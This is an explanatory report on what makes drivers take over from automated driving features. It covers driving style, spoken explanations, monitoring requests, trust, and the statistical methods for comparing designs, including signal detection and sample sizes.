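# How driving style and proactive audio change driver takeovers from automated driving

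## What takeovers, driving style and proactive audio are

Many cars can now steer and control their own speed for part of a trip. The driver can end this at any moment by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button, and researchers call this change from automated to manual control a takeover. How often it happens depends on the road, the traffic and the driver. It also depends on how assertively the car drives and what speech or sound it plays, both of which the manufacturer chooses. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to want fewer takeovers. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, had 17 Porsche employees commute for a week with a feature that controls speed, and found that drivers who took over more often were less satisfied with it. But some takeovers prevent crashes, and a change that reduces takeovers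 may also reduce these.

A car driving itself along a two-lane country road in fog might catch up with a truck doing 60 km/h, slow down and settle in behind it. One driver grows impatient after a minute and wants to overtake. Another feels uneasy, perhaps because the car follows closer than she would. Either might press a pedal and take control, or leave the automation on and wait. The car has made no mistake in either case. Hock, Kraus and colleagues (2016) put volunteers in a similar position in a simulator, with a slow car in place of the truck. Their paper, *Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining Automation in Highly Automated Driving*, lists boredom, impatience, dislike of the car's driving style and distrust as reasons for taking over from automation that is working well.

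### Level 2, Level 3 and who starts the takeover

The driver's job behind the truck depends on the car's level of automation. The usual definitions come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International wrote with the standards body ISO. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that drives itself everywhere. At Level 2, the car steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. A Level 2 feature recognises only some of what happens on a road, so if a plank slides off the truck, the driver has to respond whether or not the car does. At Level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver need not watch the road, but she must be able to resume driving when the car reaches its limits and signals her to.

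SAE International calls this second duty receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice without watching it. Under the standard, drivers at the lower levels must check the road and the feature without waiting for an alert. This includes drivers using adaptive cruise control, which only keeps speed and distance. They can glance away, as drivers of ordinary cars do at signs and radios, but they must look enough to drive competently. The levels describe the role that the design gives the driver, regardless of what she actually does, so someone watching a film in a Level 2 car is still its driver and is neglecting that role.

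At both levels the feature switches off at once when the driver wants control. (A Level 4 car, which can bring itself to a safe stop, may delay.) The levels differ in who notices that a takeover is due. A Level 3 car tracks its own operating limits and issues a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control. If the lane markings fade for a few metres, it may carry on by following the vehicle ahead, and if they stay faded, it issues the request. A less capable feature often cannot detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for. Schwager and colleagues point out that adaptive cruise control reacts to the vehicle ahead but does not react to other road users at a give-way junction, so the driver has to see the problem and step in unprompted. They report that at low levels of automation, drivers start takeovers themselves much more often than the car requests them.

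Terms vary between papers. Hock and colleagues use "takeover" only for changes to manual control that the driver initiates, and call requested ones "handovers". SAE International uses "request to intervene" only for the Level 3 signal. In this report, a takeover is any change to manual control that the driver makes, requested or not.

Many takeovers last only seconds. One of the Porsche commuters pressed the accelerator because the car had slowed too much for a bend, then let the feature control the speed again once he was through it. Raising the set speed with the lever would have served a similar purpose but would not have counted as a takeover. A takeover is needed if the car would otherwise have crashed, broken a rule or left its safe operating conditions. None of these was about to happen in the bend, so his takeover was unneeded. Comparing two designs starts with sorting takeovers into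 needed and unneeded, which is harder in practice than the definition suggests.

An unneeded takeover can also be the most dangerous event of the trip. Hock and colleagues calculated how much clear road a driver needed to overtake in their simulator. Passing the slow car took about 12 seconds from the decision to the return to the lane. In that time, the driver's car covered about 300 metres and an oncoming car at 100 km/h would cover about 335, so the driver had to see at least 635 metres ahead. At the start of the drive, fog limited the view to 200 metres. An impatient driver who took over then to pass the slow car left a dull but safe situation for a risky one, because they could not see whether an oncoming car was too close.

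### Driving style as a set of numbers

Engineers define a car's driving style through settings for speed, acceleration, braking, following distance, and the gaps in traffic that the car accepts when it turns, merges or overtakes. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier experiments and found that researchers most often defined a style by its forward and sideways acceleration and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Some also varied how far the car kept from the centre line and how often it changed lanes. Others often replayed recordings of human driving, which capture a whole style but make it hard to isolate the effect of any one setting.

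Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, published the values they gave an aggressive and a defensive car in a simulated city. Some of them, converted to metric units, were these:

| Setting | Aggressive car | Defensive car |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 84 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Acceleration | 1.9 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| Braking towards an intersection | 2.2 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² |
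| Speed in a right turn | 18 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Time-to-collision with the vehicle ahead, in one hazard | 2.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Braking in the same hazard | 6.1 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |

The two cars pulled away almost alike but differed in speed and braking. The aggressive car drove about 7 mph over the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. In another experiment, "aggressive" may mean brisk acceleration without speeding, so anyone comparing results has to check the settings each experiment used.

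Time-to-collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, shows how the settings are related. If the car approaches the truck at 100 km/h while the truck travels at 60 km/h, the closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. A car that starts braking at a time-to-collision of 4.5 seconds is then 50 metres from the truck, and one that waits until 2.5 seconds is 28 metres away. If the truck holds its speed, the gentlest steady braking that avoids contact equals the closing speed divided by twice the time-to-collision. That is 1.2 m/s² for the car that brakes early and 2.2 m/s² for the one that brakes late, with no allowance for following distance. Both cars can avoid the truck, but they are very different for a Level 2 driver to supervise, because for two extra seconds the late-braking car looks exactly like one that has failed to detect the truck. A careful driver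 may well take over during those seconds.

The literature also describes people's driving styles as aggressive or defensive. A driver's manual style is a preferred way of driving that has become habitual. Haselberger and colleagues note that habits do not necessarily change as a driver gains experience, so manual style is separate from skill. Following earlier work, Ma and Zhang distinguish the two styles by motive, with aggressive drivers concentrating on getting where they are going and defensive drivers on avoiding risk. They sorted their participants with a 24-item questionnaire about behaviour such as overtaking on the inside. A car has no such motives, and *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines its style as the patterns of control that the system generates and the occupants perceive. Experiments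 disagree on whether people want a car that drives as they do.

### Three kinds of proactive audio

Proactive audio is speech or sound that the car plays unprompted, before or during an event. It includes explanations, monitoring requests and takeover requests.

An explanation gives the reason for what the car is doing. In the fog experiment, a synthetic voice told drivers: "The fog is too dense, therefore the automation will not overtake the car." Hock and colleagues kept the wording informative and gave no instruction. Such an explanation might reduce takeovers because a driver stuck behind the truck cannot tell whether the car is staying back for safety or is unable to pass, and that doubt is one reason to take over. Knowing the reason removes some of the doubt and gives her grounds to wait. The researchers openly aimed to persuade drivers not to switch off automation that was handling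 the situation more safely than they would.

A monitoring request asks the driver to watch the road because a takeover may become necessary. Cars issue these requests because they often cannot determine early enough whether they will need help. *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* explains that radar and cameras have limited range, so the time left for a response may be short. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested a two-step arrangement in which the car issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before a zebra crossing. Seven seconds later, it issued a takeover request only if it had detected pedestrians crossing, which left the driver five seconds to act.

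The number of takeovers therefore means something different for each kind of audio. An explanation that works as intended reduces takeovers, while a takeover request that works produces one every time. A monitoring request can work perfectly without leading to a takeover, because the crossing was empty. The evidence that it worked is where the driver looked and how fast she could have responded. If a designer adds all three to a car and reports a single change in takeovers, that figure combines opposing effects.

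Drivers may also read more into a message than its designer intended. If the car explains that it is keeping its distance from the truck, a driver could take this as a promise that the car will deal with whatever the truck does next. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, observes that "please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" imply different duties for the person and different behaviour from the vehicle, and that plausible wording can change confidence without changing competence. These messages do not change the level of automation. SAE International leaves warning systems out of its scale because they do not alter the driver's role, so adding excellent alerts to a Level 2 car leaves it at Level 2.

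### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Researchers usually explain the effects of driving style and speech through trust. The standard account is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on studies of trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The driver behind the truck would not need to trust the car if she could foresee everything it would do, or if she had nothing to lose.

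In Lee and See's account, trust should match what the system can do, so more trust is not always better. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, which leads people to rely on automation where they should not. Trust that falls short of capability is distrust, which leads people to reject automation that would have helped them. Calibrated trust matches capability, so it has to change with the situation. A driver may be right to trust her car behind a truck on a clear motorway but wrong to trust it at the next give-way junction. If her confidence reflects only how the car has performed over the past year, it will be too high at the junction, even if it is accurate on average.

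The same review groups the information that trust is based on under performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). This helps explain why driving style and explanations should be studied together. Style gives the driver continuous evidence of performance, while an explanation describes part of the process and, unlike style, can be wrong about the car.

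Acceptance is a separate attitude. Ma and Zhang use the term for how pleasant, comfortable, useful and easy to use a person finds the technology. The impatient driver may be quite sure that the car will never hit the truck and still find the car unbearable. Pan and colleagues instead measure acceptance by people's intention to use an automated car, so two papers that report "higher acceptance" may not have measured the same thing.

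Reliance is a behaviour, namely whether the driver leaves the feature on. Lee and See place trust early in a chain that leads from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and finally action. Other influences enter along the way, including workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on. A driver may therefore leave on a feature she distrusts because she is tired, or switch off one she trusts because she is in a hurry. Hock and colleagues found a similar gap between trust and behaviour, since their spoken explanations delayed takeovers but hardly changed trust ratings. Feng adds that trust does not determine readiness either, because a person can hand over control willingly and be unable to take it back. In the paper's example, a driver looks up from a film when the car asks her to and replies, "I'm ready." She may have understood the road ahead, or she may just be cooperating.

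### Why a low takeover rate is hard to read

Engineers usually express takeovers as a rate, the number of takeovers per hour or kilometre driven with the feature on. The rate counts both unneeded and needed takeovers. The number of needed takeovers that drivers make depends on how many situations require one, multiplied by the chance that the driver takes over. A better-tuned driving style can reduce unneeded takeovers, and a more capable car can reduce the number of situations that require one. Both are improvements, but the rate also falls when drivers stop watching and become less likely to take over when they need to.

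Some invented figures illustrate the problem. Drivers of a Level 2 car take over 50 times per 1,000 km, and two of those takeovers are needed. After a redesign, they take over 31 times. They might now make 29 unneeded takeovers and both needed ones, or 30 unneeded takeovers and only one needed one. The rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the car would crash once every 1,000 km unless luck or emergency braking prevented it.

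There is some reason to worry about the second case. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. This link may not always hold. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. Still, higher trust and fewer takeovers are not enough to show that drivers are monitoring the automation.

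The clearest warning in their review is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, although they could have intervened at any time.

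## Counting takeovers and comparing designs fairly

To find out whether a new driving style or voice removes the right takeovers, a team must first define what counts as a takeover, then choose a measure of exposure, exclude planned manoeuvres, find the driver's first input, and finally judge whether each takeover was needed. Any of these choices can change the result more than the new design does.

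### From a log entry to a takeover

Researchers usually count takeovers by starting from a log of when the feature was on. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) built a public dataset this way from drives that they and outside contributors had recorded with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. They searched for every point where the system went from on to off, bridged gaps of less than a second, and cut a 20-second clip around each point. This produced 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, 2,585 drives and 99 car models. Openpilot was controlling the car in about a third of the clips. In the rest, the factory system drove and openpilot only recorded.

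Some driver interventions are not takeovers. Schwager and colleagues recorded 3,335 interventions by Porsche commuters in 92.8 hours, or 36 an hour, but they also counted nudges of the lever that only changed the set speed. Lever changes on straight roads made up about a fifth of the total, and without them the rate drops to about 28 an hour. The accelerator also complicates the count, because pressing it ends the automation in some cars but leaves it running in others. Two cars could therefore log different numbers of takeovers even if their drivers behave identically.

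When designs differ in speed, comparing takeovers per hour can give a different result from comparing takeovers per kilometre. Ma and Zhang's aggressive car averaged 84 km/h and their defensive car 72 km/h. If drivers took over ten times an hour in both, the aggressive car would have 11.9 takeovers per 100 km and the defensive car 13.9, only because the aggressive car covered the distance sooner. Reporting both rates reveals this effect. On a fixed route, a count per encounter (per bend, or per slow vehicle caught up with) is better still, because it compares drivers in the same situation.

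None of these measures covers driving with the feature off. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) includes an interview with a Tesla owner who avoided the car's city-driving feature whenever there were many cars on the road. If a design leads drivers to switch the feature off before every difficult stretch, its takeover rate will be low because it covers only easy roads. Comparisons should therefore report the share of each trip driven with the feature on alongside the takeover rate.

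Many takeovers have little to do with how the car drives, such as when the driver wants to turn off the road and the feature cannot turn. Wang and Zhou flagged such clips with rules based on steering, indicators and speed, then watched the videos. They labelled 4,192 clips as turns, 2,581 as lane changes and 3,090 as stops at lights or signs. These three groups make up 60% of the dataset. They also set aside 254 unusual cases. After a final check, they kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle.

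These labels are uncertain. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, they agreed with them 79.4% of the time, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With so many borderline clips, reviewers who know which design a clip came from could unintentionally bias the result, so they should label clips without that information.

The filter also discards takeovers that matter for safety, such as when a driver brakes for a red light that the car would have run. That suited Wang and Zhou's study of how drivers follow other vehicles. A team comparing designs should count these takeovers separately, because a driver lulled by a smooth ride might fail to brake.

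The log entry marks when the automation ended, but the driver may have acted earlier. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver started to brake or steer while the system was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which is negligible for most purposes. The order of events is more useful because it helps show who ended the automation. If the driver's input came first, the driver probably ended it. Otherwise, the driver may have pressed a button, or the system may have switched off by itself. Among 308 takeovers that the researchers examined more closely, 209 began with the brake and 12 showed no pedal or steering input.

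Studies also differ in how large a movement counts as input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and reports that researchers generally look for a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. Wang and Zhou instead used steering speed, requiring the wheel to turn faster than 2 degrees per second. The review measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first input. An unprompted takeover has no request, so it has no takeover time in this sense. This is one reason results from Level 3 experiments transfer poorly to Level 2 cars.

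### Why drivers take over

Schwager and colleagues asked their commuters to record a voice memo after each intervention, saying what they did, where, why, and what they had wanted from the car. The table weights each of the 17 drivers equally, so that people with long commutes do not dominate the results.

| Reason | Share of interventions | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Wanting to go faster on a straight road |
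| Limits of the system | 27.7% | Braking at a give-way junction or red light |
| Wrong input data | 12.3% | The car missed a vehicle or misread a speed limit |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% | No memo, and no clear reason in the data |

Speed changes on straight roads were the largest group, at 25.6% of all interventions, and in about 85% of them the driver wanted to exceed the legal limit. Tuning can't remove those interventions unless the manufacturer lets the car exceed the limit. Preferences also varied widely between drivers. Two of the 17 never set the speed above the limit, and six made over 80% of the corrections that delayed braking for a lower limit, so a change that pleases those six might annoy the others.

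The rank correlation between satisfaction and interventions per minute was −0.60. It was also clear for interventions in conditions the feature was designed for. For interventions outside those conditions, it was weaker, at −0.32, and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that drivers may forgive a car for failing at things it was never meant to do. That may be right, but with 17 people, a correlation of −0.32 is compatible with a strong link or with none.

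Nordhoff interviewed 103 people who drove Teslas with two Level 2 features, Autopilot and the more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta, and sorted their reasons for taking over into 35 types. People took over because they expected the car to fail, because it braked hard for no reason, or because it crept through junctions. Some reasons were social, such as a frightened passenger, a belief that the car was annoying the people behind, or embarrassment at its behaviour. Other drivers just enjoyed driving. If researchers don't record whether there were passengers in the car, they could mistake the effect of nervous passengers for an effect of the design.

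Nordhoff used software to count how often words for a reason appeared within ten words of a term for disengaging. Turns other than unprotected left turns came up 186 times, objects and events on the road 149 times, anticipated failure 138 times and frustration 17 times. These are mentions in conversation, so they do not measure how often each kind of takeover happens on the road. Some mentions also refer to the system switching itself off. The participants had volunteered through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men.

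Preference is the main reason for takeovers in the Porsche memos, while drivers in the Tesla interviews often describe worrying about what the car might do. Method probably explains part of the difference, since memos capture every trivial intervention and interviews favour the moments people remember. The features also differ, and a system that controls only speed on a familiar commute has fewer ways to frighten its driver than one that steers through city junctions. Neither breakdown of reasons can replace data on a new car.

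### Deciding whether a takeover was needed

A driver's reason for taking over is evidence that the takeover was needed, but it isn't proof. One Tesla owner took over in a turn, and his passenger remarked afterwards that the car "would have turned, but it looked scary." The takeover may have been sensible given what the owner knew at the time but still unnecessary, because need depends on what the car would have done next. Nordhoff notes that some of the takeovers in the interviews might have been unnecessary, since it is unclear whether the car would have handled the situation without the driver.

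Judging whether a takeover was needed therefore requires predicting what the automation would have done. In a simulator, the team can run the scene again without the driver. On the road, the log may contain the automation's planned acceleration, which an engineer can extend by a few seconds. The late-braking car in the earlier example is 28 metres behind the truck and closing at 11.1 m/s, so it must brake at 2.2 m/s² or more to avoid contact. If the log shows that the car was about to brake at 3 m/s², the takeover was unneeded. If it shows no planned braking and no detected vehicle ahead, the takeover was probably needed.

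The second pattern occurs on real roads. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger, such as a time-to-collision below 2 seconds, braking above 5 m/s² or a large drift from the lane centre. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the log. This is suggestive, but the log does not show which vehicle the factory system was following, and the system may have detected the vehicle without the log recording it.

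Screening takeovers by signs of danger is also biased, because most of the signs come from the seconds after the takeover. It flags a startled driver who brakes hard for a shadow but misses an attentive driver who spots a stalled car early and eases off, even though only the second takeover was needed. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of calm takeovers and have a separate label for cases they cannot decide. If they judge 6 of 100 takeovers needed, 80 unneeded and 14 undecidable, the number needed is between 6 and 20.

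### Why time-to-collision keeps falling after a takeover

In 2,031 of Wang and Zhou's clips, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation ended. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation ended than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation ended. Vehicles moving in and out of the lane do not explain the pattern, because the share was 78.4% in the 994 clips where the car stayed behind the same vehicle.

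A reader could easily conclude that the drivers made things worse. But time-to-collision would often fall in these clips even if every driver responded well. Let *s* be the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the car brakes than the vehicle ahead. The paper derives the rate at which time-to-collision changes:

d(TTC)/d*t* = −1 + *s* × *b* / *c*²

Without braking, time-to-collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only once the braking rate *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap to the vehicle ahead. Steady braking at half that rate, *c*²/(2*s*), is enough to avoid contact. A driver who brakes at a rate between these two will therefore avoid the vehicle ahead, even though time-to-collision keeps falling at first.

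Suppose she takes over 50 metres behind the truck, closing at 11.1 metres per second, with a time-to-collision of 4.5 seconds. She must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more to avoid contact, and at more than 2.5 m/s² to make time-to-collision rise at once. She brakes steadily at 1.5 m/s². Time-to-collision falls for about four seconds, to 3.4 seconds, then rises, and she matches the truck's speed with almost 9 metres to spare. Her takeover would count towards the 78.5%, even though the car would have hit the truck after 4.5 seconds if she hadn't braked.

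Selection adds to the effect because drivers tend to take over when an approach already looks bad, so takeovers and low values would go together even if every takeover helped. Researchers would have to compare the same approach with and without a takeover to find out whether takeovers cause danger. Wang and Zhou state that their data cannot show what would have happened had the automation stayed on. The same problem applies to crashes that follow takeovers.

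Wang and Zhou also used the dataset to study why drivers took over. They modeled how people brake by fitting a standard car-following formula to 822 cases of driving after a takeover, then used the model to simulate how a person would have driven during each second before a takeover. They compared the real car with the simulated driver on looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, or the inverse of time-to-collision. When the real car produced more looming, they called the difference excess looming.

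They applied this to 1,887 approaches, 308 of which ended in a takeover within three seconds. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second. At a time-to-collision of 4.5 seconds, that increment equals a difference of only about 0.2 seconds in time-to-collision. The result is consistent with drivers taking over when the car brakes later than they would, which can reflect the car's driving style as well as a failure. It is weak evidence on its own, because adding excess looming to a model that already included closing speed and looming raised the model's accuracy score only from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

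### Separating poor detection from reluctance

A log of takeovers leaves out those that should have happened but did not. Continuous recording captures some of these missed takeovers as near misses or emergency braking. In a simulator, researchers can identify all of them because they plant the failures themselves. With records of both completed and missed takeovers, a team can use signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to how people detect faint signals. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the method.

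Supervising a Level 2 car fits the theory reasonably well. Some situations need a takeover and most do not, and in each one the driver either takes over or leaves the automation on. The hit rate is the share of situations needing a takeover in which she takes over. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other situations in which she takes over anyway. Here is an invented comparison of two designs, each tested in 1,000 situations, 50 of which needed a takeover:

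| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed takeovers made (of 50) | 45 | 35 |
| Failures missed | 5 | 15 |
| Unneeded takeovers (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| All takeovers | 140 | 54 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | 0.76 |

Signal detection theory assumes that each situation gives the driver some impression of danger. The impression is stronger on average when a takeover is needed, but it varies, so some harmless situations seem more dangerous than some that need a takeover. The driver takes over when the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity describes how well she can tell the two kinds of situation apart, and is the distance between their average impressions, measured in standard deviations.

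The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28. Sensitivity is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), which for design A is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. The criterion is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. It is 0 when the driver has no bias toward acting or not acting, and positive when she is reluctant to act. For design B, *z*(0.70) is 0.52 and *z*(0.02) is −2.05, so sensitivity is about 2.58 and the criterion is 0.76.

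So the drivers of design B recognise trouble as well as the others, but they wait for stronger evidence before acting. Takeovers fall by 61%, and missed failures triple. Several common statistics would hide this. The share of correct decisions rises from 90% to 96.6%, because most situations are harmless and leaving the car alone is usually right. The share of takeovers that were needed rises from 32% to 65%. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the hit rate, false-alarm rate and share of correct responses all mix sensitivity with willingness to respond.

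With a better design, drivers might still catch 45 of the 50 failures but make only 19 unneeded takeovers. Sensitivity would rise to 3.34, and missed failures would stay at 5. Total takeovers would fall to 64, still slightly more than design B's, so ranking the designs by fewest takeovers alone would put design B first.

Compared with A, design B avoids 76 unneeded takeovers but misses 10 more failures. B is preferable only if one missed failure is less bad than 7.6 unneeded takeovers. That seems very unlikely when an unneeded takeover causes a second's irritation and a missed failure could end in a collision.

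The distinction also affects which remedy to choose. Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. The remedies that followed would have failed if the inspectors had lost the ability to see the faults. Researchers have begun to apply the same measures to driving. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (2026) reports that reaction times increased less for people with higher sensitivity when they used semi-automated driving, and it interprets a strict criterion as hesitance to intervene.

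Sensitivity is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread. Yes-or-no decisions aren't enough to test this, but asking drivers to rate how dangerous each situation seemed would allow a check. The team also has to decide where one situation ends and the next begins, which isn't obvious in a continuous drive. With only 50 failures, each sensitivity in the table has a margin of error of between 0.4 and 0.5, so the trial could miss a noticeable difference between the two designs.

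Very small studies also make it more likely that drivers catch every failure, which puts the hit rate at 100% and makes sensitivity infinite. WISE's statistics tutorial *Signal Detection* describes a conventional fix, which is to cap the rate at (*N* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the number of failure trials. The cap turns a perfect record into 80% with 5 failures and 98% with 50. Two teams whose drivers missed nothing would then report quite different sensitivities just because one planted more failures.

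### How many drivers a trial needs

Suppose drivers take over three times per drive in the current car, and the team hopes that a new design will reduce this to two. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if it exists, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard approximation for the number of drivers in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance₁ + variance₂) / (difference in means)²

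The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the variance is three times the mean, the two variances are 9 and 6. Each group then needs 7.85 × 15 / 1², or about 118 drivers, which makes about 236 in all.

The variance of the takeover counts is the most debatable assumption. If every driver had the same tendency to take over and each takeover were independent of the last, the variance would equal the mean and 40 drivers per group would be enough. But drivers differ, which raises the variance. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people drove a simulated Level 3 car along 33 km of motorway. They took over 1.32 times on average in a low-risk drive and 3.32 times in a high-risk one, with a variance of about 1.2 times the mean in both. At that ratio, the trial needs 48 drivers per group. However, everyone in that experiment met the same road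 and events. Commutes and traffic vary on public roads, so three times the mean is a more prudent guess there. Estimating the variance from a small pilot would be better than using either figure.

A study needs far fewer people if each person drives both designs, because each driver serves as their own comparison. If drivers' counts under the two designs have a correlation of 0.5, about 61 people in total are enough. However, the first drive may affect the second. Recording more takeovers from the same people doesn't replace recruiting more people, because one impatient driver can supply dozens of events that all reflect the same impatience. Wang and Zhou accounted for this by treating the driver, not the clip, as the unit when they estimated uncertainty.

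A trial large enough to detect fewer takeovers may be far too small to detect missed failures. By a similar calculation, distinguishing a hit rate of 90% from one of 70% takes about 59 situations that need a takeover for each design, and distinguishing 90% from 80% takes nearly 200. At the rate of two such situations per 1,000 km used in the invented figures earlier, reaching 59 requires almost 30,000 km of driving per design. The Porsche commuters covered 4,334 km. A road trial of ordinary size can therefore show that a new design reduces takeovers while providing almost no evidence about whether it is safe, which is the main reason to plant failures in a simulator.

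### Testing style and audio together

Ma and Zhang counted takeovers under two driving styles, and Hock and colleagues tested spoken explanations in a car whose style stayed the same. Putting the two results side by side does not show what happens when a manufacturer changes both. An explanation might help most in a car whose driving alarms people and do little in one that gives them no cause for alarm. Invented averages for takeovers per drive illustrate the problem:

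| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive car | 5 | 3 |
| Defensive car | 2 | 2 |

A team that compares the silent aggressive car with the talking defensive one will see takeovers fall from 5 to 2 and may credit the voice, even though the voice made no difference in the defensive car. If the team tests the voice only in the aggressive car, it will expect the voice to remove two takeovers per drive in any car.

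A factorial design avoids both errors by testing all four combinations. It shows the effect of the voice in each car, and the difference between those effects is the interaction, here two takeovers per drive. It also uses drivers efficiently, since each one contributes to the estimates for both style and audio. Averages can still mislead, because the voice in the table removes one takeover per drive on average, which doesn't match its effect in either car. The team also needs to count hits and false alarms for each combination, because a voice could replace needed takeovers with unneeded ones without changing the total.

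With equal groups, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many drivers as detecting an average effect of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and the noise in both adds up. A trial that needs 236 drivers to detect an average change of one takeover would need over 900 to detect an interaction of the same size. Most experiments have far fewer drivers, so the two changes may still affect each other even when an experiment finds no significant interaction.

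A study needs fewer drivers if it tests each one repeatedly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in a larger factorial experiment that crossed three traffic densities with three memory tasks. Each of the 57 participants made takeovers in all nine combinations. The order followed a Latin square, which spreads each combination evenly over early and late positions so that practice does not favour any of them.

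### What simulators, repetition and trust ratings distort

Drivers in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so Ebinger and colleagues tried to add some risk with money. Before the high-risk drive, they told participants that half their payment depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount. The same drive also had heavy rain, poor visibility and a car that swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the swerves from that of the money or the weather. The swerves were not dangerous in themselves, so many of these takeovers may have been unnecessary by a strict definition, even though taking over was a reasonable response to a car behaving oddly in the rain.

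Takeover times measured in a simulator may not carry over to the road either. The review by Liang and colleagues cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. The average across 520 cases from the research literature was 2.72 seconds. The comparison is rough because the drivers and situations differed as well as the setting. Takeover times also have a long tail, so some drivers need far more time than the average. Simulators are more reliable for comparing two designs, because both are tested under the same artificial conditions. This helps only if those conditions don't affect one design more than the other, and a car that brakes late could well feel less alarming to someone who cannot be hurt.

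Drivers who face repeated takeover requests learn to expect them. In the nine-scenario experiment by Liang and colleagues, the car requested a takeover between 30 and 60 seconds into every session, so by the third or fourth session a participant would know roughly what was coming. A Latin square balances this effect between conditions, but participants are still more prepared than a commuter whose car has not failed in a year. The researchers also excluded 16 takeovers in which people had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press a button. That was sensible for measuring responses to requests, but a study of unprompted takeovers would need to include the early ones.

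Drivers' first experiences with an automated car can also affect whether they take over later. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students videos of an automated car. The car handled the first ten situations perfectly for one group and failed in all ten for the other. Both groups then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times, depending on the session. Each video paused before the outcome so that the students could say whether they wanted to take over. Trust ratings soon matched the car's record in both groups, but choices to take over still depended on the first ten videos. If every driver tests two designs in the same order, researchers could mistake such a carry-over for an effect of the second design. Ebinger and colleagues always ran the low-risk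 drive first, and argue that this did no harm because trust usually grows with use, which would have worked against their result. This argument holds for an increase in takeovers, but if takeovers had fallen in the second drive, they could not have separated the effect of risk from that of practice.

In the video experiment, Ayoub and colleagues measured how often participants' choices matched what the car could handle. They matched more often in the group that had first seen only successes. But in the session with one failure in 20 videos, a person who never took over would have scored 95%. A higher score could therefore mean better judgement or just a habit of leaving the car alone. Counting hits and false alarms separately would distinguish the two.

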